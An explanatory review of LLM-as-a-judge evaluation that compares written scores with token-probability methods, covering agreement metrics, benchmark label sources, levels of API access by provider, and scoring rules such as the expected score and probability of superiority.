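# Black-box and white-box access to judge models: do token probabilities improve agreement with human ratings?

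## What does a judge model produce, and how is its agreement with people measured?

A judge model is a language model that scores texts, or chooses between them, in place of a human rater. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots, to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, and to produce training signals for other models. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but many users receive only the score itself, because access to the probabilities depends on the model and on how its owner offers it. Researchers have asked whether using those probabilities brings a judge closer to human ratings. The answer depends partly on what "closer" means and on whose ratings are the standard.

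Human ratings of text are slow and expensive to collect. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, are cheap because they count the words that a text shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that these counts often miss what makes a story or a set of instructions good, and an open-ended question may have no reference answer. A judge model can rate an answer without a reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for people who vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Much of the later research reuses its data.

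### Scoring one text or comparing two

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates a single text on a fixed scale. For example, one template in the survey by Gu and colleagues has the judge rate a news summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of four dimensions. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two texts, and the judge picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) distinguish this from a hybrid they call pairwise scoring, in which the prompt contains both texts but the judge gives each its own score.

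Comparing every pair of chatbots soon becomes unwieldy, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem and allows a new chatbot to be added without rerunning the old ones. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) chose it for these reasons in *The BiGGen Bench*, a benchmark covering 103 models. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores may fail to distinguish two texts of nearly equal quality. They also expect absolute scores to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model is replaced.

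Pairwise prompts introduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the two similar answers to several judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders. Zheng and colleagues then count contradictory verdicts as a tie, while Wang and colleagues average the two outputs.

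### One judgment, step by step

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as the digit 4. Suppose the prompt contains an article, a summary, and an instruction to rate the summary from 1 to 5 and output only the number. The model processes the whole prompt and then computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier that token is to come next. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

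$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T = 1$ the logits enter the formula unchanged. An invented example, which ignores the small share that goes to tokens other than the five digits:

| Score token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
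| Probability at T = 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The last step, decoding, picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one, so the judge writes 4. The model has computed all five probabilities by this point, but the user sees only the 4. The user doesn't see that 5 had a probability of 32%, and a second summary with 95% on 4 would receive the same score.

Sampling, the alternative to greedy decoding, draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution before the draw. At 0.7, the probability of a 4 in the example rises from 48% to 55%, so nearly half of all runs still print another number. Real judges show similar variation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) drew ten scores for each response from twelve judge models at temperature 0.7 and checked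 how often a single score matched the most frequent of the ten. It matched 70 to 80% of the time for the steadiest judges, including the 70-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and 40 to 50% of the time for some smaller ones. Greedy decoding removes this randomness but also hides how close the second most likely score was.

Pairwise comparison follows the same steps, with tokens such as "A" and "B" in place of digits. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the judge writes out its reasoning before the score, so the score token's probabilities depend on that reasoning.

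### Measures of agreement

To test a judge, researchers take texts that already carry a label and compare the judge's output with the labels. Five measures recur.

- Pairwise accuracy: the share of pairs in which the judge puts the preferred text first. Wang and colleagues give half a point for a tie, so a judge with 6 pairs right, 2 tied and 2 wrong scores 70%. Guessing scores 50%.
- Pearson correlation: how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a judge gives every text exactly one point more than people do, the correlation is a perfect 1.
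- Spearman correlation: the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. If people give four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 9, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.90.
- Kendall correlation: the share of pairs that judge and people order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. If the judge swaps the bottom two of four texts, five pairs agree and one does not, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.
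- Mean squared error: the average squared gap between prediction and label, where lower is better. A judge that puts the chance of the first text being better at 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if people prefer the first text and 0.64 if they prefer the second.

A judge maximises its expected accuracy by picking the more likely winner, even if that response's chance of winning is barely above 50%. Expected squared error is lowest when the judge's number equals the true probability, so it also penalises false confidence. With labels of 0 and 1, squared error is the same as the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts.

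The measured agreement depends considerably on the choice of correlation. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that rates answers on separate skills, compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human labellers and reported correlations of 0.73 (Pearson), 0.68 (Spearman) and 0.54 (Kendall) for the same set of ratings. Comparing a Kendall figure from one study with a Pearson figure from another therefore cannot show which judge agrees better with people. Agreement also depends on whether the correlation is computed over whole systems or single summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) computed Kendall correlations between the average scores of whole summarization systems, and averaging over a hundred articles reduces noise that remains in a correlation over single summaries.

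### How far people agree with each other

No judge can agree perfectly with human raters who disagree with one another. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, who voted on pairs of answers from six models. On the first turn, two people agreed in 63% of cases when ties were counted (33% by chance) and 81% when ties were left out (50% by chance). GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, in 66% of cases with ties and 85% without. The two ways of counting are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites the 63% as a sign of low human agreement but compares it with the 50% chance rate, which applies only when ties are left out.

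Experts do not always agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In SummEval, five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarization rated the same summaries. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements. They could see each other's scores in that round, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the ratings towards the first-round average. The average crowd score and the average expert score for a summary were almost uncorrelated, so a judge's measured agreement with people on SummEval depends heavily on which group's ratings are used.

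Averaging several raters' scores reduces noise, which can make a judge seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied answers in eight Indian languages, each with three independent human ratings. On whether an answer met the constraints of its task, the judges' Pearson correlation with a single rater was 0.42, below the 0.47 between two raters. Their correlation with the mean of all three raters was 0.52, which made them seem better than people. A fair comparison has to measure the judge and a human rater against the same reference.

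Selecting the clear cases also raises scores. Wang and colleagues compute accuracy on MT-Bench only for items where the human votes were unanimous, which keeps 1,132 of 1,814. That is reasonable if each item needs a clear right answer, but the result is little evidence of how well a judge does on pairs where people disagreed. For squared error, they keep every item and use the average vote as the label.

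### Where the labels come from

Papers often describe a benchmark as a test of human preference when people supplied only some of its labels, or none in the sense of independent ratings. Six benchmarks matter most for the comparisons between written scores and probabilities:

| Benchmark | What the judge does | Human ratings? | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Rates summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities | Yes | Three experts and five crowd workers per summary |
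| MT-Bench | Compares chatbot answers | Yes | Votes of 58 labellers |
| FLASK | Rates answers from 1 to 5 on relevant skills | On a subset | Ten labellers on 200 prompts; GPT-4 for the full set |
| BiGGen Bench | Rates answers from 1 to 5 on a rubric specific to the prompt | On a subset | 3,236 human ratings; five judge models for the full set |
| LLMBar | Picks the answer that follows the instruction | No rating panel | Choices of the benchmark's creators |
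| RewardBench | Picks the better answer | No rating panel for the core set | Curated pairs with human verification |

Readers have to check whether a study that uses FLASK or BiGGen Bench relied on human or GPT-4 labels. Girrbach and colleagues report the two separately, with 2,780 human ratings and 68,805 GPT-4 ratings for BiGGen Bench. They also use the name MT-Bench for two datasets, the human votes and a set of 320 single ratings. Of their five single-rating benchmarks, they list human scores only for FLASK and BiGGen Bench, not for MT-Bench.

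A judge may agree with GPT-4's labels only because it shares GPT-4's preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues' Indian-language data give some reason to worry about this. On linguistic acceptability, they found a correlation of 0.36 between one judge and another but only 0.21 between judges and people. Human labels are imperfect too. Ye and colleagues observed that their labellers leaned towards the middle of the scale and were prone to fatigue on demanding items such as code.

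LLMBar, a benchmark built by Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs of answers, each with one that follows the instruction and one that does not. To limit disagreement, the team edited or dropped any pair without an objectively better answer, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs. In 319 of the pairs, the worse answer tends to have a surface appeal, such as a more polished tone, so a judge that picks correctly can check whether an answer follows an instruction. The benchmark does not test whether a judge shares people's preferences between two acceptable answers.

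*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea more widely. It tests reward models, which score answers during training, and was designed to avoid human-preference test sets, on which annotator disagreement caps accuracy at about 60 to 70%. Of the 2,985 pairs in its core set, 984 pair correct code with buggy code. Others pair a refusal with a harmful reply, or a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. People verified the pairs, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues describe RewardBench as human-annotated, but no panel rated the answers. Its hardest chat section takes 419 of its 456 pairs from LLMBar, so results on the two benchmarks are not independent evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recycled prompts with new ones written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it.

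## What can be read from a judge at each level of access, and who offers it?

A judge's user may see only a single digit, every number the model computes, or something in between. The table continues the earlier example of a judge that writes a 4 with a probability of 48% and whose next most likely score is a 5. It lists what a user receives at each level of access and what that level adds.

| Level of access | What the user receives | What it makes possible |
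|---|---|---|
| One written answer | 4 | A score or a verdict |
| Repeated answers | 4, 5, 4, 4, 3, ... | Estimating each score's probability from how often it appears |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | 4: −0.74; 5: −1.14; 3: −1.74; ... | Reading those probabilities from one answer |
| All logits | One number for every token in the vocabulary | Computing the probability of any verdict, however unlikely |
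| Activations | The numbers the model computes on the way to the logits | Training a probe |
| Weights | The model itself | Retraining the judge on human ratings |

### From one answer to its probabilities

A judge's written answer comes from greedy decoding if the user can set the temperature to zero, and is otherwise a random draw. The newest closed models often no longer allow this setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists an error for any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* advises deleting the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Experiments that used greedy decoding therefore cannot be repeated exactly on these models.

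Interfaces also differ in how much of a judge's reasoning they show. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of Claude's reasoning before it answered, but the OpenAI-compatible one does not.

Repeated answers reveal the spread of a judge's scores, but slowly. If a score has probability $p$ and the user draws $n$ independent answers, the estimated probability has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

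In the example, the score of 5 has a probability of 32%. Estimating that probability from ten answers gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a hundred answers reduce it to about 5 percentage points. Some interfaces return several answers to one request, which saves sending the prompt again. Anthropic's compatible interface returns only one answer per request, so ten answers take ten requests.

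Log-probabilities make the sampling unnecessary when the judge writes its score straight away. For each token of the answer, the interface returns the logarithm of that token's probability and the same for the most likely alternatives. Raising $e$ to the log-probability recovers the probability, so a log-probability of −0.74 becomes $e^{-0.74}$, or 0.48. One request then gives the 48% and the 32% without sampling error.

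Commercial interfaces cap the number of alternatives, usually at 20 tokens per position, according to *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026). To test the cap's effect, Gulati and Wunder had three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with a yes or a no. They computed the probability of "yes" relative to "no" first from the whole vocabulary and then from the top 20 tokens alone. Across six pairings of model and dataset, the chance that a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one differed by less than 0.0001 between the two versions. In the worst pairing, neither verdict appeared among the top 20 tokens in 7 of 4,883 judgments.

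This is good evidence that a cap of 20 does little harm to a yes-or-no judge. A judge that scores from 1 to 100 spreads its probability over many more tokens, so a cap can leave out some of them and shift an average computed from the rest.

Full logits remove the cap. They add less than one might expect about the tokens that a capped interface already shows. At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of token $i$ is

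$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's logit. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits. In the example, the 4 and the 5 have logits of 2.0 and 1.6 and log-probabilities of −0.74 and −1.14, and both gaps are 0.4. The gain from full logits lies in the rest of the vocabulary. A user can look up a score that the judge would almost never write, or add together all the spellings of a verdict, including the rare ones.

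### Inside the model

Before a model computes its logits, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. These activations may contain information about a text's quality that the score token does not convey. To look for it, a user runs the judge on labeled texts, records the activations at a fixed point, and trains a probe to predict the labels from them.

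At the end of the prompt, just before the judge gives its verdict, Gulati and Wunder recorded the output of every attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. They ranked the heads by how well each separated correct from incorrect solutions in the training data, then fed the outputs of the top 32 into a small neural network, the probe. They trained each probe on roughly 7,000 labelled solutions. Using the judge's token probabilities requires no labels, so comparing the two also compares a trained method with an untrained one.

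A user who has the weights can fine-tune the judge, which means continuing its training on new examples, such as texts with human ratings. The user can also choose the training objective, for example to minimise the squared difference between the judge's expected score and the average human rating.

Users can fine-tune some models without access to the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In such an arrangement, the customer supplies training examples and the provider runs the altered model, so the customer never sees its activations. A user can therefore have one of the later levels of access in the table while lacking an earlier one. Providers can also drop the option, and OpenAI's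 reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model.

### Black-box, grey-box or white-box?

Researchers usually sort these levels into "black-box" and "white-box" access, sometimes with "grey-box" in between. They agree that seeing only the text is black-box and that full access to the internals is white-box, but three works from 2026 place token probabilities in three different categories.

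Charnock and colleagues ask how much access outside evaluators should get when they test a model for dangerous capabilities, and they sort access by how much of the model a company exposes. Their grey-box category includes token log-probabilities, logits, a limited view of activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access begins with full access to activations and gradients (the signals that direct training) and the freedom to choose the training objective.

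*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on judges and of judges' uses in security, has only two categories of access, "black box (text as output)" and "white box (logits as output)". It applies them to a group of papers on judges in applied settings such as water treatment, banking and recommender systems. Eleven of those papers are listed under black-box. One of the eleven is also the only entry under white-box, and it merely mentions the option. Hardly anyone in this group considered reading the probabilities, but the group is too small and specialised to represent research on judges in general.

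Gulati and Wunder treat the probability of "yes" as a black-box score and the probe on the activations as a white-box score. They count the probability as black-box because an outsider can get it through any commercial interface that returns log-probabilities, without access to the model's internals.

Each definition suits its own paper, but results stated in these terms do not carry over from one paper to another. In Al Masoud and colleagues' terms, a finding that white-box judges agree with people better than black-box judges do would mean that probabilities agree better than written scores. In Gulati and Wunder's terms, the same finding would mean that activations agree better than probabilities, which needs separate evidence.

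Access levels are clearer when named for what the user can see. With text-only access, the user sees only what the judge writes, however many times they query it. Probability access adds some or all of the token probabilities, as logits or log-probabilities. With weight access, the user runs the model and can read its activations and change its weights. In the strict sense of the older terms, text-only access is black-box and weight access is white-box.

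### Which providers return token probabilities?

As of December 2026, the strongest closed models mostly offer text-only access. The evidence is firmer for some of them than for others.

| Model | Does the provider's interface return token probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not |
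| Gemini 3 series | No, on the evidence of forum posts |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not through the OpenAI-compatible interface |

In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove every log-probability field from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never return probabilities.

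GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects requests that set the model's reasoning effort to "none". If the GPT-6 rule still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't return token probabilities either, but this is an inference from two sources, one of them second-hand.

Some reasoning models provide token probabilities only when reasoning is switched off, so a developer building a judge with one has to choose between its built-in reasoning and its probabilities. With reasoning off, the developer can still prompt the judge to write a chain-of-thought in its visible answer and put the score at the end.

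The exception has not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers reported that with reasoning off, several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Users of a judge need those alternatives because the probability of a 4 does not show whether the rest lies on 3 or on 5. One developer later found that the request worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its smaller version, so the errors were probably faults rather than a policy.

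Google offered token probabilities and later withdrew them. In July 2025 it added log-probabilities to the Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The interface returned the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), which announced the feature, described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box", another use of the term.

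The evidence for the withdrawal comes from Google's developer forum. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities through either of Google's interfaces, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one agrees with the error message "Logprobs is not supported for this model", which a user posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* That user had been getting log-probabilities from the same preview models until that day. The reply covers only the 3.X models, so a developer who wants to use Gemini 4 as a judge should send a test request before relying on its probabilities.

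Anthropic's compatible interface accepts requests for log-probabilities but does not return them. Anthropic lists the field as "ignored" in requests and "always empty" in responses, with no exception for any model, and the same page covers Claude Fable 5.2 by name. Because the request produces no error, a developer who moves a judge from an OpenAI model to Claude may not notice the loss until the scoring code receives no log-probabilities. Anthropic offers this interface mainly for trying out its models, and these entries do not settle what its native interface returns.

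### Why a provider might withhold them

OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's compatibility page and the reply on Google's forum don't explain why log-probabilities are left out. But sharing them is a documented security risk. Charnock and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, warn that outsiders can analyse log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

One of the details at risk is the hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers from which a model computes its logits. Suppose it is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The model multiplies the 4,096 numbers by a fixed matrix to get 100,000 logits, so the lists of logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, whatever the prompt. An outsider who collects more than 4,096 complete lists can find the hidden dimension by counting how many are independent of one another. Log-probabilities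 differ from logits by one constant per list, which adds at most one more direction. A cap of 20 tokens makes this analysis harder because it hides nearly all of each list.

Giving access to activations and gradients is riskier. Charnock and colleagues write that an outsider may be able to use them to recover some of the model's parameters, or even its weights.

Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage these risks without refusing access altogether. A provider could let approved evaluators run selected grey-box and white-box methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. Access to a judge therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the model. An evaluator with a special agreement might read probabilities, or even activations, that the same company withholds from ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues add that most outside evaluators still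 see only the model's outputs, sometimes with its chain-of-thought.

### Probabilities without open weights

Some closed models have returned token probabilities. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-4o, but its API returned the log-probabilities of the top tokens, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has both the weights and the probabilities, but some companies that host these models return only the text.

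Researchers can therefore test the value of probabilities on a closed judge by scoring GPT-4o's judgments of the same answers with and without them. Comparing an open-weight judge that provides probabilities with a closed judge that returns only text changes both the model and the access, so the result cannot show which made the difference.

The two kinds of access also differ in how long they last. Users of the Gemini 3 previews lost access to token probabilities without changing their own code. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside researchers need lasting access to the same version of a model to replicate one another's results. A downloaded open-weight judge provides this, though these models trail the best closed ones. A study that uses probabilities from a closed model can be repeated only while the provider keeps both the model and the log-probability field available.

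## How are token probabilities turned into a score?

A user with access to token probabilities gets a probability for each possible score, but usually wants a single number or verdict. The most common way to get one is to calculate the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Other methods compare the full score distributions of two texts, or use the probability that the judge answers "yes" or prefers one text. An older approach uses the probability the model assigns to the text itself, rather than to a judgment of it.

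### The expected score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced the expected score for prompted judges in *G-EVAL*. Their prompt contains the task, the criteria for one quality such as coherence, and a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand. The judge then fills in a form with a score. Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using only that written score. One digit often dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores hardly varied. The models also kept to whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many texts tied. Their replacement is

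$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \, p(s_i)$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the possible scores and $p(s_i)$ is the probability of each. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so they estimated them from 20 sampled answers.

Suppose a judge rates two texts from 1 to 5 and gives no probability to 1 or 2:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
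| Text B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

For text A, the sum is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.30. The judge outputs a 4 for both texts, but its second most probable score is 5 for text A and 3 for text B, so A has the higher expected score.

The formula assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. A text that receives a 4 with certainty and a text that is equally likely to receive a 3 or a 5 both have an expected score of 4. If human raters treat the step from 4 to 5 as larger than the step from 3 to 4, the second text should score higher. The most probable score and the median do not depend on this assumption, because neither uses the size of the steps.

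### What the written score discards

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue formally against the written score in *TrustJudge*. They prove that two distributions with different entropies (entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are) can have the same most probable score but different expected scores. For example, a judge that puts 95% on 4 and 5% on 3 gives a distribution with much lower entropy than the judge of text A. Both write a 4, but their expected scores are 3.95 and 4.30 respectively.

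The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but the expected score does not separate every pair, because any single number loses some information about the distribution. A certain 4 and an even split between 3 and 5 are very different judgments with the same expected score. The expected score can even merge two distributions that the written score keeps apart. A text with 60% on 5 and 20% each on 2 and 3 has a written score of 5 but an expected score of 4, the same as a certain 4. A finer distinction between two texts is useful only if it is correct, and a theorem about the judge's own probabilities cannot establish that.

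*TrustJudge* also tests whether a judge is consistent with itself. A pair of texts counts as a conflict if the judge's separate scores for them disagree with its verdict when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.3% of pairs conflicted when the judge wrote its scores on a 5-point scale. This fell to 15.8% with G-Eval's expected score and to 14.9% with the full TrustJudge method. The full method asks for a score on a 100-point scale and normalizes the probabilities to sum to 1, but most of the improvement came from using an expected score.

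Expected scores may reduce conflicts with direct comparisons partly because they rarely tie. If two texts have equal scores but one wins the direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict. Breaking these ties at random would also resolve about half of these conflicts.

### Other ways to compare two distributions

Wang and colleagues define several alternatives to the expected score in their study of judgment distributions. In the definitions below, $X_A$ and $X_B$ are scores drawn independently from the judge's distributions for texts A and B.

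- Median: the score at which the cumulative probability, counted from the bottom of the scale, reaches 50%.
- First percentile: the same with 1% in place of 50%, so even a small chance of a bad score lowers the result.
- Risk-averse mean: the expected score minus the lower semi-deviation, which measures how far the distribution extends below its mean. For a score $X$ with mean $\mu$, the result is $\mu - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu - X, 0)^2]}$.
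- Probability of superiority: $P(X_A > X_B) - P(X_A < X_B)$, which runs from −1 to 1.
- Quantile comparison: line up the two distributions percentile by percentile, then subtract the share of percentiles at which B is higher from the share at which A is higher.

Applied to texts A and B, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Text A | Text B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 4 | 4 | Tie |
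| Expected score, rounded | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Median | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| First percentile | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Expected score | 4.30 | 3.70 | A ahead by 0.60 |
| Risk-averse mean | 3.93 | 3.29 | A ahead by 0.64 |
| Probability of superiority | n/a | n/a | A ahead, 0.48 |
| Quantile comparison | n/a | n/a | A ahead, 0.60 |

The 0.48 is the probability that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for the other text (0.5425), minus the probability that it is lower (0.0625). Every rule that gives each text a whole number produces a tie here, including rounding the expected score. A developer who rounds an expected score to fit a rubric can therefore lose the distinction that the expected score was meant to recover.

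The rules that rank A first here can disagree on other pairs. In the earlier comparison of a certain 4 with an even split between 3 and 5, the expected score and the probability of superiority both produce a tie. Under the risk-averse mean, the certain 4 ranks well ahead because the other text's score drops to 3.29. This rule suits a task in which an answer may be excellent but may also contain a serious mistake.

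Wang and colleagues point out that the probability of superiority can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three texts are rated from 1 to 9, and each has three equally likely scores: 2, 4 and 9 for the first, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first text beats the second in five of the nine possible pairs of scores, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often. All three have an expected score of 5. A developer who needs a full ranking of many texts is safer with a rule that gives each text its own number.

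### Yes-or-no questions and pairwise comparisons

Instead of asking for a number, a prompt can ask whether a text is correct, or whether it meets a given standard. The score is then the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Gulati and Wunder compute it as

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

where $Y$ is the total probability of all the tokens that express a "yes" at the point where the verdict begins, and $N$ is the same total for "no". This is the expected score on a scale where "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1.

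In a pairwise comparison, the user averages the probabilities over both orders to offset position bias:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(A) + p_1(B)} + \frac{p_2(A)}{p_2(A) + p_2(B)}\right)$$

Here $p_1$ contains the probabilities when text A comes first, and $p_2$ contains the probabilities when text B comes first. The second prompt usually labels text A as "B", so the code has to swap the labels back before averaging.

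Suppose the judge prefers text A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, and with probability 0.4 when B comes first. A user who sees only the two written verdicts has to record a tie, because they contradict each other. A user who sees the probabilities can average them to get 0.65, so A wins. If being first adds a fixed amount to a text's log-odds of being preferred, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, averaging always selects the text that the judge would prefer without position bias, but real position bias may not be this regular.

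*TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities from the two orders in the same way but keeps "tie" as a third outcome, then picks the outcome with the largest total. With Llama-3.1-70B, this lowered the share of inconsistent sets of five answers from 15.2% to 4.4%. A set is inconsistent if its preferences form a circle (such as A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. The baseline recorded every contradictory pair of verdicts as a tie, which made the second kind of inconsistency common. The share of verdicts that exactly matched the human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

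In pairwise scoring, the judge gives each text a score. It writes the first score before it computes the probabilities for the second, so the second distribution depends on the first score. Getting the full joint distribution on a 9-point scale would take nine runs, each with a different first score filled in. Wang and colleagues instead use one run for each order of the texts, fixing the first score at its most probable value and reading the distribution of the second.

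### The likelihood of the text itself

Before prompted judges became common, researchers used language models to score texts without asking for a judgment at all. They gave the model a source, such as a news article, and calculated how probable it found the summary. For a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and a source $x$, the score is

$$L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

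Dividing by $m$ keeps the score from falling just because a text is long. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the main versions of this score in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, a study of judges for software engineering. BARTScore used BART, an early text-generation model. GPTScore extended the idea to 19 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters and added the quality being judged to the prompt. A third method, FFLM, compares a summary's probability with and without the source article, on the assumption that the article makes a faithful summary more likely.

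This likelihood measures how predictable the wording is, whereas a judge's score is the model's answer to a question about quality. The two are often related, since garbled text is both improbable and bad. But likelihood also falls when a good summary uses an unusual word and rises when a dull one uses a cliché. Averaging also hides small but serious errors. In a summary of 100 tokens, a wrong year might lower the log-probability of one token by 3, which lowers the average by only 0.03. A rare but correct surname could lower the average by the same amount.

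Likelihood scoring also needs more access than the expected score does, because the user must see the probability of every token in a text that the model did not write. Wang, Guo and colleagues had to use davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, because later ones return probabilities only for tokens they generate.

In their tests on 450 responses that two people had rated, GPTScore's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.35 for translating code, 0.45 for generating it and −0.15 for summarising it. GPT-4o, prompted for a score, reached 0.79, 0.57 and 0.23. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than davinci-002, which GPTScore used, so the differences can't be attributed to the scoring method alone. Liu and colleagues report closer results on SummEval, where GPTScore's average Spearman correlation was 0.417, compared with 0.401 for their own method with GPT-3.5 and 0.514 with GPT-4.

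Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) returned to likelihood as the score in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* They took 1,323 scientific papers from 12 disciplines, each with a summary of earlier research, the research question, the paper's actual hypothesis and fifteen incorrect alternatives. They gave seven open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters the summary and the question, followed by one hypothesis at a time, and ranked the hypotheses by average log-probability, highest first. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 all sixteen hypotheses in one prompt and had it list the five most plausible.

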